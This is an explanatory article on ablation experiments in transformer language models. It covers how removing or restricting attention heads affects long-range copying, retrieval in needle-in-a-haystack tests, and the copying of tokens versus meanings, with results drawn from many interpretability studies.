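# Attention heads needed for long-range copying, multi-step reasoning and translation: what removal experiments show

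## What does removing an attention head mean, and what can it show?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Almost all current ones are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that carry information from one place in the text to another, and a typical model has hundreds or thousands of them. Since 2019, researchers have been switching off heads in trained models to learn what each one does. In some of these experiments, removing a few per cent of a model's heads, or fewer, left it unable to copy from far back in its context, follow a chain of reasoning, or translate. Researchers disagree about how well the model's other abilities survive. Switching off heads requires access to the model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from models with public weights and up to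 a few tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

### The attention head

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a block that processes every position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vector. At any point, this running total is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

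A head performs two operations. The first settles where it reads. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. The head working at position $i$ gives each position $j$, up to and including its own, an attention weight:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices that the model learned in training, $d$ is the length of the two vectors under comparison, and the softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The second operation settles what the head writes:

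$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

The value matrix $W_V$ extracts information from each position, the attention weights mix it, and the output matrix $W_O$ converts the mixture into what the head adds to the stream at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it passes on. A head may put nearly all its weight on one earlier name and pass on the name itself, or only the fact that it was a name. The attention weights can look the same in both cases, which is one reason to intervene on heads instead of only observing them.

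An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so removing one head is a well-defined operation. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiply each head's term in the sum by a switch $\xi_h$. The head works as usual when the switch is 1, and setting it to 0 removes the head's term without changing anything else in the layer. Later layers do change, because they receive a different sum.

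### Three ways to take a head out

At the last word of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a head might put most of its attention on "Colosseum" and write a vector that raises the score of "Rome". It might also write a component that is the same for every text, and later layers might have come to depend on that component.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. This removes the head's support for "Rome", but it also removes the constant component of the output, so if the model then produces nonsense, we can't tell which loss caused it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation.

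Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a stated set of texts. If the set is a few thousand sentences about landmarks, the average keeps the constant component and whatever those sentences have in common, such as the information that a place name should come next, but removes what is specific to the Colosseum. An average over text of all kinds would remove more, so a report of mean ablation means little unless it specifies the texts.

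In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the head's output, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and replaces the same head's output with the saved one. If the score of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The choice of second prompt determines what the test can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, which would show where the model represents the language but might miss the components that recall the fact.

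Patching can also be done in two directions. Copying the Louvre output into the Colosseum run tests whether the head's normal output was necessary for "Rome", while copying the Colosseum output into the Louvre run tests whether that output is enough to produce "Rome". The two ablations resemble only the necessity test. They also tend to push the model further from its usual internal states than patching does, so how much performance drops depends partly on the method.

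### Ranking heads, and the random-head control

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and there are more than $10^{23}$ ways to choose ten of them. That is too many to test, so experimenters rank the heads and then remove them, starting with the highest-ranked.

The obvious ranking removes each head alone and measures the fall in the score. Michel and colleagues also tried a cheaper one. They computed how strongly the model's prediction error would respond to a slight turn of the switch:

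$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the error on text $x$, and the average runs over many texts. This method was faster than removing heads one at a time and gave a better order for removing many heads. Other studies rank heads by their behaviour, such as how often a head attends to the token that the model is copying.

Researchers then remove heads in groups of growing size and plot performance against the number removed. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version with a fixed stopping point. It aimed to make models tell the story of Cinderella, or explain how to make a sandwich, in the manner of people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. The method zero-ablates each head alone, ranks the heads by how aphasic a trained classifier rates the resulting text, and adds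 heads to the removed set in that order until the classifier's probability passes one half. It then restores every head it can without dropping below that threshold. This produced the intended deficit in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target. The restoration step matters for interpreting the final set, because a ranked list usually includes heads that the effect doesn't need. The procedure can still miss two heads that can each stand in for the other, because removing either one alone seems harmless and both therefore rank low.

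Suppose removing the thirty top-ranked heads halves a model's accuracy. Removing any thirty heads might have done the same, so a random-head control removes thirty heads chosen at random, preferably in many separate draws. Only the drop in accuracy beyond what the random removals cause counts as evidence about the chosen heads.

The random control becomes harder to interpret as the sets of removed heads grow. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablated groups of heads linked to the continuation of repeated sequences. In GPT-2-large, an older OpenAI model, one such group contained 184 of the 720 heads. Removing it scored 108.5% on the study's measure of damage, but the random controls scored 20.3% and 23.9%, which the study attributes to the size of the group. The removal also raised the model's prediction error on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, making the correct next token about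 120 times less probable on a geometric average, so the model had lost much more than the ability to continue repeated sequences. Sets containing only a few per cent of the heads are appealing largely because their results are easier to interpret.

The damage from removing a head can also look different depending on where in the model it is measured. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) removed heads that seemed to help very small models tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, this did measurably more harm than removing baseline heads. But the difference seen in early layers could vanish by the final layers, which suggests that the functions of different heads overlap.

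### What a loss can and cannot show

If removing attention heads hurts performance clearly more than the control does, the intact model was relying on those heads for the task. This causal finding is stronger evidence than any observation of attention patterns, but it applies only to that task and to texts like the ones in the test.

If removing a head makes a model fail at a task, that head may still do only part of the task. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Removing the head makes the completion fail, although the head does not itself raise that score. Removing any other necessary step would also make it fail, so removal alone does not distinguish a component that moves information from one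 that combines it.

A head whose removal harms one task may also serve others. An experiment that measures only copying would give the same result whether the removed heads served just copying or much of the model's processing.

A removal that does no harm is even weaker evidence. In some models, later components make up for a missing head within the same run, which is called self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation was about 70% of the lost effect, so a head may matter about three times as much as its removal suggests. They also warn against relying on accuracy when many components each contribute a little. Accuracy measures only whether the right answer ranks first, so if removing one component is enough to change the top answer, that component can look like the whole mechanism. A graded measure, such as the gap between the logits of the right and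 wrong answers, avoids much of this problem.

### Specific loss, general loss and dissociation

Experimenters have to test several abilities after the same removal to find out whether the removed heads serve one ability or many. A loss is specific if one ability falls clearly more than comparable ones. It is general if many abilities fall, as you would expect if the removal damaged processing they all use. The scores below are invented to show these patterns, and each removal takes out 20 heads.

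| Heads removed (invented data) | Copying | Translation | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| 20 at random | 88 | 84 | 79 |
| Set A | 30 | 82 | 78 |
| Set B | 87 | 25 | 77 |
| Set C | 45 | 41 | 38 |

Removing set C impairs performance generally, but the result would look impressive in a study that tested only copying, because the copying score falls by 45 points, compared with 2 when random heads are removed. Removing set A specifically impairs copying. Neuropsychologists, who have long inferred how the brain is organised from which abilities survive an injury, call the pattern in set A's row a single dissociation, meaning that one ability is lost while another is preserved.

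Removing set A harms copying and spares translation, and removing set B does the reverse. Together these results make a double dissociation, which rules out the possibility that copying is merely the more fragile task. That possibility is often hard to exclude with a single dissociation. Copying a long code fails if one character is wrong, while a translation can include several poor word choices and still score well, so any moderate damage might harm copying first. But if copying were merely more fragile, removing set B should have wrecked copying as well as translation.

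Experiments rarely produce a full double dissociation. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every head in a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family a gate with a value between 0 and 1. They tuned the gates to destroy performance when a task was presented as ten worked examples but preserve it when the same task was presented mainly as a written instruction, then repeated the tuning with the formats swapped. They tuned on five word tasks and tested on a sixth. When the test task was turning singular nouns into plurals, the gates meant to spare the examples format lowered accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. The gates meant to spare the instruction format lowered accuracy from 98% to 0% with examples, but also from 98% to 21% with instructions. This is half of a double dissociation, because only the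 first set of gates preserved the format it was meant to spare. According to the paper, the spared format was preserved in both directions for two of the six tasks, English–French word translation and putting verbs into the past tense. Because the gates were tuned to separate the two formats, success on a task not used in the tuning is stronger evidence than the size of the gap.

Removing different heads can also cause different kinds of errors. *Translation Heads* (2026) reports that removing 1% of a model's language heads makes it drift between languages, while removing 1% of its translation heads damages the meaning.

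### Why a large loss from a few heads is surprising

In an early experiment, Michel and colleagues took an English-to-French translation model and zero-ablated, one at a time, the 96 heads in its encoder, which relate the words of the source sentence to one another. They scored the output by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly, and half of those raised it. The largest fall was 0.53. With 96 tests at the 1% significance level, about one significant change would be expected by chance. When they removed many heads together, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, and 40% of those in the language model BERT, before performance fell noticeably.

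Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* that the important encoder heads in models translating from English tended to have recognisable functions. Some attended to the neighbouring word, some followed a grammatical relation such as that between verb and object, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model lowered its score by 0.15 BLEU, and the specialised heads were the last to go. But the encoder went on training while it lost heads, and some functions moved to the remaining ones. The result therefore shows how few heads a model can be trained to work with, more than how many the original model was using, and later experiments on frozen models do not contradict it.

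Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) tested this redundancy further in a follow-up study, *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*. They trained models in which seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer had fixed attention patterns, such as "always read the previous word". The best standard-size model with fixed heads scored 24.85 BLEU on English-to-German translation, compared with 25.02 when all heads were learned. But disabling the previous-word pattern lowered the score by between 2.3 and 5.7 BLEU, while disabling the current-word pattern barely lowered it.

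Fewer heads seem dispensable in more recent models, at least on hard tasks. Across four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Nam and colleagues classed 63% of heads as irrelevant to a set of syntax tasks but only 39% as irrelevant to mathematics. When they repeated each fit from ten random starts, 84% of heads were classed as helping or hindering a task in at least one fit. On syntax and common-sense questions, few heads were classed this way in every fit, so a head that is dispensable in one configuration may be needed in another.

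The early experiments mostly tested how many heads a model could lose if the least useful went first, so they don't show that a model can lose any 1% of its heads with little harm. Later experiments test how few removals are enough to damage a model if the most useful heads go first. A model that tolerates the first kind of removal can still be badly damaged by the second. Michel and colleagues had already found one example. They removed fifteen heads, about 5% of the model's 288, leaving only the best head in the last layer of the attention that links the translation to the source sentence. The translation score fell by 13.56 BLEU, more than a third of the total.

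## Which heads does a model need to copy from far back in its context?

Copying suits removal experiments well because the right answer is a fixed string and the experimenter knows exactly where it appears in the context (the text available to the model when it predicts the next token). Copying was also one of the first abilities that researchers traced to a particular kind of head.

### Repeating what followed last time

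Suppose a letter mentions "Ottoline Brandt" on its first page and "Ottoline" again on its second. "Brandt" is then a good guess for the next token, even if the name never occurred in the model's training data. The general pattern is

$$[A][B]\;\ldots\;[A]\;\rightarrow\;[B]$$

and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call a head that completes it an induction head. The fuller name, token induction head, distinguishes it from heads that carry over the meaning of a whole word.

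The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Brandt" records that "Ottoline" came before it. The later head is the induction head proper. At the second "Ottoline", it attends to the position with that record and raises the score of "Brandt". Removing either head should stop the copying.

Researchers find token induction heads by giving the model a sequence of random tokens twice. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and its output raises that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the model can't be completing a phrase from its training data.

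Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from its context by comparing its prediction error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. Removing the induction heads from small models greatly reduced this gain. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational. For example, the heads form at the same early stage of training as the gain appears. Their contexts were only 512 tokens long, so the experiments don't show how a model copies from tens of thousands of tokens back.

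A token induction head also needs a cue that appeared earlier in the context. If a reader asks for the surname of the engineer who wrote the letter, the question may share no words with the passage that contains the answer.

### The needle test and the retrieval score

Greg Kamradt's needle-in-a-haystack test, from 2023, covers that case. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long text on other subjects, the haystack, and asks a question that only the needle answers. One well-known needle is advice for visitors to San Francisco to "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day". The tester varies the length of the haystack and the depth of the needle, which is how far into the text it appears.

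Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this test to look for the heads that do the copying. Their criterion applies at the moment when the model writes a token of its answer. A head copies that token if the token belongs to the needle and the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token inside the needle. With $k$ for the tokens of the needle and $g_h$ for those that head $h$ copies, the head's retrieval score is

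$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the model writes the ten words "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", and each word counts as one token. One head's largest attention weight falls on the matching word nine times and, at "Park", on the opening of the haystack, so it scores 0.9. Another head matches only "Dolores" and "Park" and scores 0.2. A third gives the matching word 40% of its attention every time but gives the first token of the text 45%. It scores 0, even if what it passes on helps the model, because the score records only where a head's attention peaks.

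Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model, combining three needles, 20 haystack lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score across these tests exceeded 0.1. That cut-off is a convention, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats it as an adjustable setting. A head can average 0.1 by copying a tenth of the needle every time or by copying the whole needle in a tenth of the tests. Both kinds exist in a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to 80,000-token contexts, where 12 heads copied at least one token in every context tried and the rest did so only in some.

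Across four model families, between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly 0. Only 3% to 6% passed the threshold, and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5.

The heads a model uses for long-range copying tend to stay the same when developers train it further. The heads' scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.91 between a base model and its variants, such as a chat version or one adapted to longer texts. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored heads differently and found similar stability. When Qwen3-8B was adapted to read images too, 46 of its 58 top heads for text stayed the same.

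The correlation between model families was below 0.1, but this is weak evidence that the families copy in different ways. The calculation matches heads by their position in the network, and nothing in training makes the nineteenth head of layer 16 perform the same function in two models that started from different random weights.

### Removing the retrieval heads

In work first posted in April 2024, Wu and colleagues removed heads in order of retrieval score and tested the models on new needles. The long-context Llama-2-7B scored 63.6 without its top 20 of 1,024 heads, compared with 94.7 without 20 random heads. Removing the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, brought the score below 50 in all three models whose scores the paper plots. Removing 50 random heads did far less damage.

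The errors changed as more heads were removed. At first the model gave part of the answer, for instance the park without the sandwich. With more heads removed, it invented answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. In those cases the top retrieval heads attended mostly to the first few tokens of the text, which researchers call an attention sink because attention there contributes little to the output. The gradual decline suggests that each head copies some of the tokens, so the model copies only part of the answer when one is missing.

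The needle test is artificial, so Wu and colleagues also tried extractive question answering, in which the answer is a piece of a supplied document. They used paragraphs from recent news articles, so that the model could not have learned the answers in training, and had GPT-4 write the questions. They scored the model's answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

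| Heads removed from Mistral-7B-Instruct | F1, top retrieval heads removed | F1, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 56.7 |
| 100 | 32.3 | 55.4 |

The paper gives the damage as "9.2% and 23.1%". These figures match the gaps between the two columns at 50 and 100 heads, so they are differences in F1 points between the two kinds of removal. Compared with the intact model, F1 falls by 8.2 and 23.4 points, or 15% and 42% of the original score.

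Removing 50 heads therefore lowered the question-answering score by about a seventh, although removing that many had more than halved needle scores in other models. Part of the difference may come from F1, which gives credit for partial answers. The heads chosen for copying a needle may also differ slightly from those a model uses on realistic documents. The same removals also harmed answers that the model reached through a written chain of thought.

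The basic result has held up in newer models. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, used a simpler detector, which checks whether a head's attention peaks on the needle just as the answer begins. The needle was a random five-character passphrase. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the 87 heads the detector found lowered accuracy from 100% to 0%, while removing 87 random heads did not lower it at all. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the detected heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 58%, and removing random heads again caused no loss.

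Retrieval heads are not spread evenly over the layers, so a random control may take most of its heads from layers where removal does little harm. A layer-matched control addresses this by drawing the same number of random heads from each layer as the chosen set contains. Li and colleagues used one on a vision-language model and still found that removing the detected heads did more damage. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found the same with a layer-matched control when it zero-ablated heads in models that had to find the next relevant record in a list. It also chose the heads on one set of inputs and tested their removal on another, so the result can't come from heads that happened to suit the test items.

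On harder material, removing even random heads lowers scores considerably. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about long slide decks. Its score fell from 71.2% to 8.9% without the detected heads, and to 52.6% without random heads. For long documents, the corresponding scores were 48.2%, 5.7% and 32.2%. So only about 44 of the 62 points lost on slides, and 27 of the 43 lost on documents, are specific to the detected heads.

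### Which heads are active at each token

A retrieval score averages over hundreds of tests, so it could hide changes from one token to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying criterion separately at every token of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads met the criterion at any one token. Of the heads that met it at either of two neighbouring tokens, only about 28% met it at both. Over all the tests, 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met it at least once.

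They then removed the heads active at each token:

1. The model predicts the next token as usual, and the experimenters discard the prediction but note which heads were copying.
2. They remove those heads and run the model again from the same point.
3. The token from the second run goes into the answer, and the procedure starts again for the next one.

For comparison, the study removed the same average number of heads from the top of a fixed ranking, or at random. The needle was a random 36-character identifier, which the model had to reproduce exactly. With the active heads removed, Llama-3.1-8B failed at nearly every combination of haystack length and needle depth. Removing top-ranked or random heads caused failures at only some of them. The pattern was similar on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. For that test, the study counted a head as active if enough of its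 attention went to the supporting facts.

The comparison favours the active heads in two ways. The procedure removes a dozen heads of either kind at each token, but the active dozen changes from token to token, so it removes more active heads than fixed heads over the whole answer. It also removes exactly those heads that are attending to the right token at that moment. Strict scoring then magnifies any difference. If an identifier takes twenty tokens and a damaged model gets each one right 90% of the time, it reproduces the whole string only 12% of the time.

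A fixed list of 100 heads seems to include most of the active heads in Lin and colleagues' data, although they conclude that even long fixed lists miss most of them. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of heads that two sets share divided by the number in either. Between the active heads and a fixed list, this fell from 0.35 for the top 20 heads to 0.12 for the top 100. But a list of 100 heads can't have a high similarity to a set of 13, even if it contains all of them, because the two sets together hold at least 100 heads. A similarity of 0.1236 therefore requires at least 12.4 shared heads on average. Since 13.0 were active on average, about 95% of them must have been on the list, assuming that both averages cover the same tokens. The same calculation gives at least 89% for each of the other four models.

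On this reading, a model has a fairly stable pool of about a hundred retrieval heads. A dozen of them handle any given token, and which dozen changes from token to token. This fits the earlier removal results, since removing the top 13 or 20 heads leaves most of the pool in place, while removing 50 or 100 takes out a large part of it.

The study also looked for self-repair. When the experimenters removed five or more active heads, between 4.5 and 7 previously inactive heads among the top 20 fixed heads began to copy. But accuracy still fell from 100% to 0% when they removed up to 20 active heads at each token with a haystack of 5,000 tokens.

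### Heads that connect the question to the evidence

The copying criterion applies only while the model writes its answer, but by then the model has already read the question, and some heads may have begun to find the relevant passage. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, scored heads at that earlier stage. Let $q$ be the tokens of the question and $D^*$ the tokens of the passages that contain the answer. The score is the share of a head's attention that goes from the question to those passages:

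$$\text{QRscore}(h)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i\in q}\;\sum_{j\in D^*}A^{h}_{ij}$$

If a question has eight tokens, and a head gives the right passage 30% of its attention at four of them and 10% at the other four, it scores 0.2. The head need not give any single token its largest weight. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the needle test with 70 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about information scattered through long chat histories. Its wrong passages resemble the right one much more than the filler text in an ordinary needle test resembles the needle.

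In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top 32 heads by this score, about 3% of the total, almost eliminated success on the needle test. Removing the top 32 by the original score did much less harm, even though that score was designed around the needle test. The two top-32 lists shared 8 heads and the two top-64 lists shared 32, whereas chance would give overlaps of 1 and 4. The two methods therefore find related heads but rank them quite differently. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 16 heads chosen by the new score did clearly more harm than removing 16 chosen by the original, but the gap was narrower at 32.

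Most of the improvement seems to come from the new score rather than the more realistic data, at least in Qwen2.5-7B. Without removing any heads, Zhang and colleagues ranked passages by the attention they received from each set of heads, then measured the share of relevant passages that ranked near the top. That share was 70.7% for the original heads, 79.7% for those chosen by the new score on needle data, and 83.2% for those chosen by the new score on LongMemEval. In Llama-3.1-8B the three figures were closer, at 81.5%, 83.4% and 85.6%, and the two changes contributed about equally. *DySCO* (2026), a method that adjusts attention while a model generates text, uses query-focused heads because they carry over well to different realistic tasks.

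Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the heads they identified matter more, but an experiment by Li and colleagues suggests a reason. They removed heads either during the whole run or only while the model was writing its answer. Removal during the whole run did much more damage, so part of the retrieval happens while the model is reading. A score that starts at the first token of the answer can't detect heads that act earlier.

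It is therefore unwise to assume that a model has one correct list of retrieval heads. Bayram compared two detectors, one applied just before the answer and one that tracks attention as the model writes it. Of all the heads that either detector found, both found 47% in OLMo-2-7B and only 22% in Qwen2.5-7B. Partly different lists can all be correct, in the sense that removing the heads on any of them breaks the test. One set of heads may locate the passage while another fetches its words, and the model would need both.

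Some retrieval heads may also be token induction heads. Once a model has written "eat a sandwich", its answer is repeating the needle, so a head that only continues repeated sequences will attend to the right next word. Such a head would get a high retrieval score without having found the needle in the first place. Bayram says only that the two kinds of head need not be the same.

### Is the loss about distance?

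These heads are known for helping models read long texts, which suggests that removing them should not affect copying from nearby text. The table arranges needle-in-a-haystack results by text length. The two results from Li and colleagues are for text needles hidden in a mix of text and images.

| Model | Length of text in tokens | Heads removed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B (Bayram) | 1,024–4,096 | 87 (8.5%) | 0% |
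| Qwen2.5-7B (Bayram) | 1,024–4,096 | about 60 (7.5%) | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (Li and colleagues) | 8,000–35,000 | 58 (5%) | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, long-context (Wu and colleagues) | 5,000–100,000 | 20 (2%) | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (Li and colleagues) | 100,000–131,000 | 58 (5%) | 9.1% |

The models and the numbers of heads removed differ too much for precise comparisons, but copying clearly fails in short texts as well as long ones. Li and colleagues report severe failures at every needle depth they tried. In Bayram's tests, the needle could appear as late as nine-tenths of the way through the text, only about a hundred tokens before the question in the shortest texts. An accuracy of 0% means that the model missed those needles too. Wu and colleagues give examples in which a model without its top 100 retrieval heads garbles a single sentence it has just been given to paraphrase.

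Models use largely the same heads to copy at different context lengths. Li and colleagues found that about 71% of the top heads for text at 8,000 tokens were still among the top heads at 128,000. When they removed the heads found at 8,000 tokens, retrieval failed in texts of more than 100,000, and the heads found at 128,000 tokens were just as necessary in short texts. The high correlations that Wu and colleagues found also suggest this. The original Llama-2-7B handles 4,000 tokens, and its version for 80,000 tokens mostly uses the same heads.

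Some evidence nevertheless suggests that retrieval heads are adapted to long range. Most current models represent position by rotating each head's query and key vectors, whose match sets the attention weight. Some pairs of coordinates rotate quickly from one token to the next, while others rotate so slowly that they barely change over thousands of tokens. A head can therefore use the slow pairs to match a question with a passage at almost any distance. When Bayram set the 32 slowest of the 128 coordinates to zero in the retrieval heads, accuracy fell from 100% to 18%. Zeroing 32 random coordinates left accuracy at 98%, and zeroing the slow ones in other heads of the same layers had no effect. The damage grew with the length of the text, although the longest texts tested had only 8,192 tokens.

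Removing the heads called "long-context" stops a model from copying from its context at almost any range, so the name describes where people noticed the problem more than what the heads do. Complete removal can't further distinguish whether the heads are specific to long-range copying or copy at any range, because it removes everything they do at every distance.

### Limiting heads to recent text

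A gentler intervention leaves the head in place and restricts what it can read. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, developed it to save memory, since a model normally has to store information about every earlier token for every head. They let some heads attend only to the first few tokens of the text and to a window of recent ones. In the notation of the formula for a head's output, the limited head at position $i$ writes

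$$h_i' = W_O\sum_{j\in S_i} A'_{ij}\,W_V x_j$$

where $S_i$ contains only the first and the most recent positions, and $A'_{ij}$ are the attention weights rescaled to sum to 1 over them. The head keeps all its learned matrices and carries on as before with nearby text.

Limiting a head isolates long-range access better than removing it does. Zero ablation removes the head's constant output, its processing of nearby words and its access to distant passages all at once, so any of these losses could cause a wrong answer. Limiting the head mainly removes its access to distant passages. When a text fits inside the window, $S_i$ contains every position and the limited head behaves exactly like the intact one. So if the model fails when the target lies outside the window, the reason must be that the head can no longer reach it.

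The separation isn't perfect, since attention that would have gone to a distant passage has to go somewhere else, which may make the head's output unusual. Keeping the first tokens available reduces this problem, because they act as an attention sink and can absorb the redirected attention.

In a preliminary test on Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues hid a passkey in a long text and limited some heads to reading only the first and most recent tokens. Limiting the retrieval heads severely damaged the model's ability to reproduce the passkey, while limiting the other heads, which they call streaming heads, had almost no effect. They then defined a retrieval head as one that significantly changes the model's output when limited in this way, regardless of where its attention usually peaks.

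To find these heads, they gave each one a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and mixed its two possible outputs:

$$\alpha\cdot(\text{full attention})+(1-\alpha)\cdot(\text{limited attention})$$

Training adjusted only the gates and left the model frozen. It used long texts with ten hidden passkeys of 32 words each, and moved as many gates as possible towards 0 while keeping the model's final internal state close to normal. Heads whose gates stayed high kept full attention, and the rest became streaming heads. Choosing heads this way worked better than choosing them by their attention patterns.

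A long-context version of Llama-2-7B performed about as well as the intact model on the needle test with only 25% of its heads reading the whole text. A version of Llama-3-8B needed no more than 50%, in texts of up to a million tokens. Restricting heads also had little effect on short tasks. With half its heads kept from reading the whole text, Llama-3-70B scored 79.35% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 79.38% intact, and 47.09% on the programming test MBPP, compared with 47.85%. These results show that streaming heads don't need access to distant text, but not whether retrieval heads have other functions at short range, because the retrieval heads kept full attention throughout.

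A quarter or half of the heads is many more than the 3% to 6% that pass the retrieval-score threshold. Part of the gap arises because some models share keys and values between heads. In Llama-3-8B, heads share them in groups of four, so the method has to treat each group as a unit, and all four heads keep full attention if one of them needs distant text. But Llama-2-7B has no such groups and still kept 25%. The larger figure is the share of heads that is enough to preserve nearly all of a model's performance on long texts, whereas Wu and colleagues measured how few heads have to be removed before copying breaks down, so a model can depend heavily on 50 heads and still use 200 others to read distant text.

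## Does copying exact words need different heads from carrying over meaning?

A needle test requires a model to reproduce an exact string from its context, but many other tasks depend on meaning rather than exact wording. A translation must keep a word's meaning but change its form, and a question may describe something that has another name in the text. Heads that copy one token at a time seem poorly suited to these tasks. For example, "pommes de terre" can take four tokens and "potatoes" two, so a model can't translate the phrase by matching tokens one to one.

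Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models copy by two routes, one for tokens and one for meanings. The idea comes from psychologists' distinction between two routes in reading, one from letters to sounds and one from the written word directly to its meaning. People with deep dyslexia have lost the letter-to-sound route. In 1966, Marshall and Newcombe described one such patient, who read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school".

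A language model processes tokens instead of letters. The bird name "waxwing", for example, may be split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Token induction heads would copy the word in three steps, one for each token. A concept induction head would carry over the whole word at once. Feucht and colleagues set out to find and remove such concept heads.

### Two scores for the same head

They used activation patching. The intact prompt contains random tokens, "waxwing", a line break, the same random tokens again, and then "w" alone. A model can predict that "ax" comes next by attending to the first half. In the corrupted prompt, new random tokens replace the entire first half, so attending to it no longer helps. They run the model on the corrupted prompt, but at the last random token, just before "w", they replace one head's output with the output it had there in the intact run.

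They then measure the probability of "ax" one position later. A head that copied only the next token, "w", would not help predict "ax", because the prompt already contains the "w". If "ax" becomes more probable, the head probably carried information about the rest of the word too.

The token score uses the same procedure with random tokens in place of the word, and measures the probability of the first of them at the patched position itself. Write $P_h$ for a probability with head $h$ patched and $P$ for the same probability without patching. The two scores are

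$$\text{concept}(h)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\big(P_h(c_2)-P(c_2)\big)$$

$$\text{token}(h)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\big(P_h(r_1)-P(r_1)\big)$$

where $c_2$ is the second token of a word or name $c$, and $r_1$ is the first token of a random sequence $r$. The set $C$ held 1,024 names and other subjects of factual sentences.

A head might have a high concept score only because it copies several tokens at a time, whatever they are. Feucht and colleagues checked this by measuring each head's effect on the second token of random sequences. Some heads did have an effect, but in every model the largest was at most a third of the largest for real words and names.

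The scores are very small. The top concept head in Llama-2-7B scored 0.0011, a rise of about 0.1 percentage points, and the next head scored roughly a tenth as much. Differences this small don't establish that the heads matter, so the ranking has to be tested with removal experiments.

Attention patterns support the distinction between the two kinds of head. When Llama-2-7B repeats a phrase containing "windowpane" and has just reached "the", its token induction heads attend to "window", the next token. Its concept induction heads attend to "ane", the last token of the next word, where earlier research found that models collect a word's meaning. A few heads do both. Concept induction heads sit mostly in the early-middle layers, while token induction heads are more scattered and more common in late layers. Heads' scores for the two roles were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated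 in Llama-2-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

### Removing each kind of head

For the removal tests, Feucht and colleagues gave the models word lists. A prompt might contain a numbered list of ten French words, followed by a numbered list of English translations with the tenth left for the model to fill in. Other prompts asked for synonyms, antonyms or capitalised versions of English words. Two tasks required copying the first list exactly, one with English words and the other with nonsense made from random tokens.

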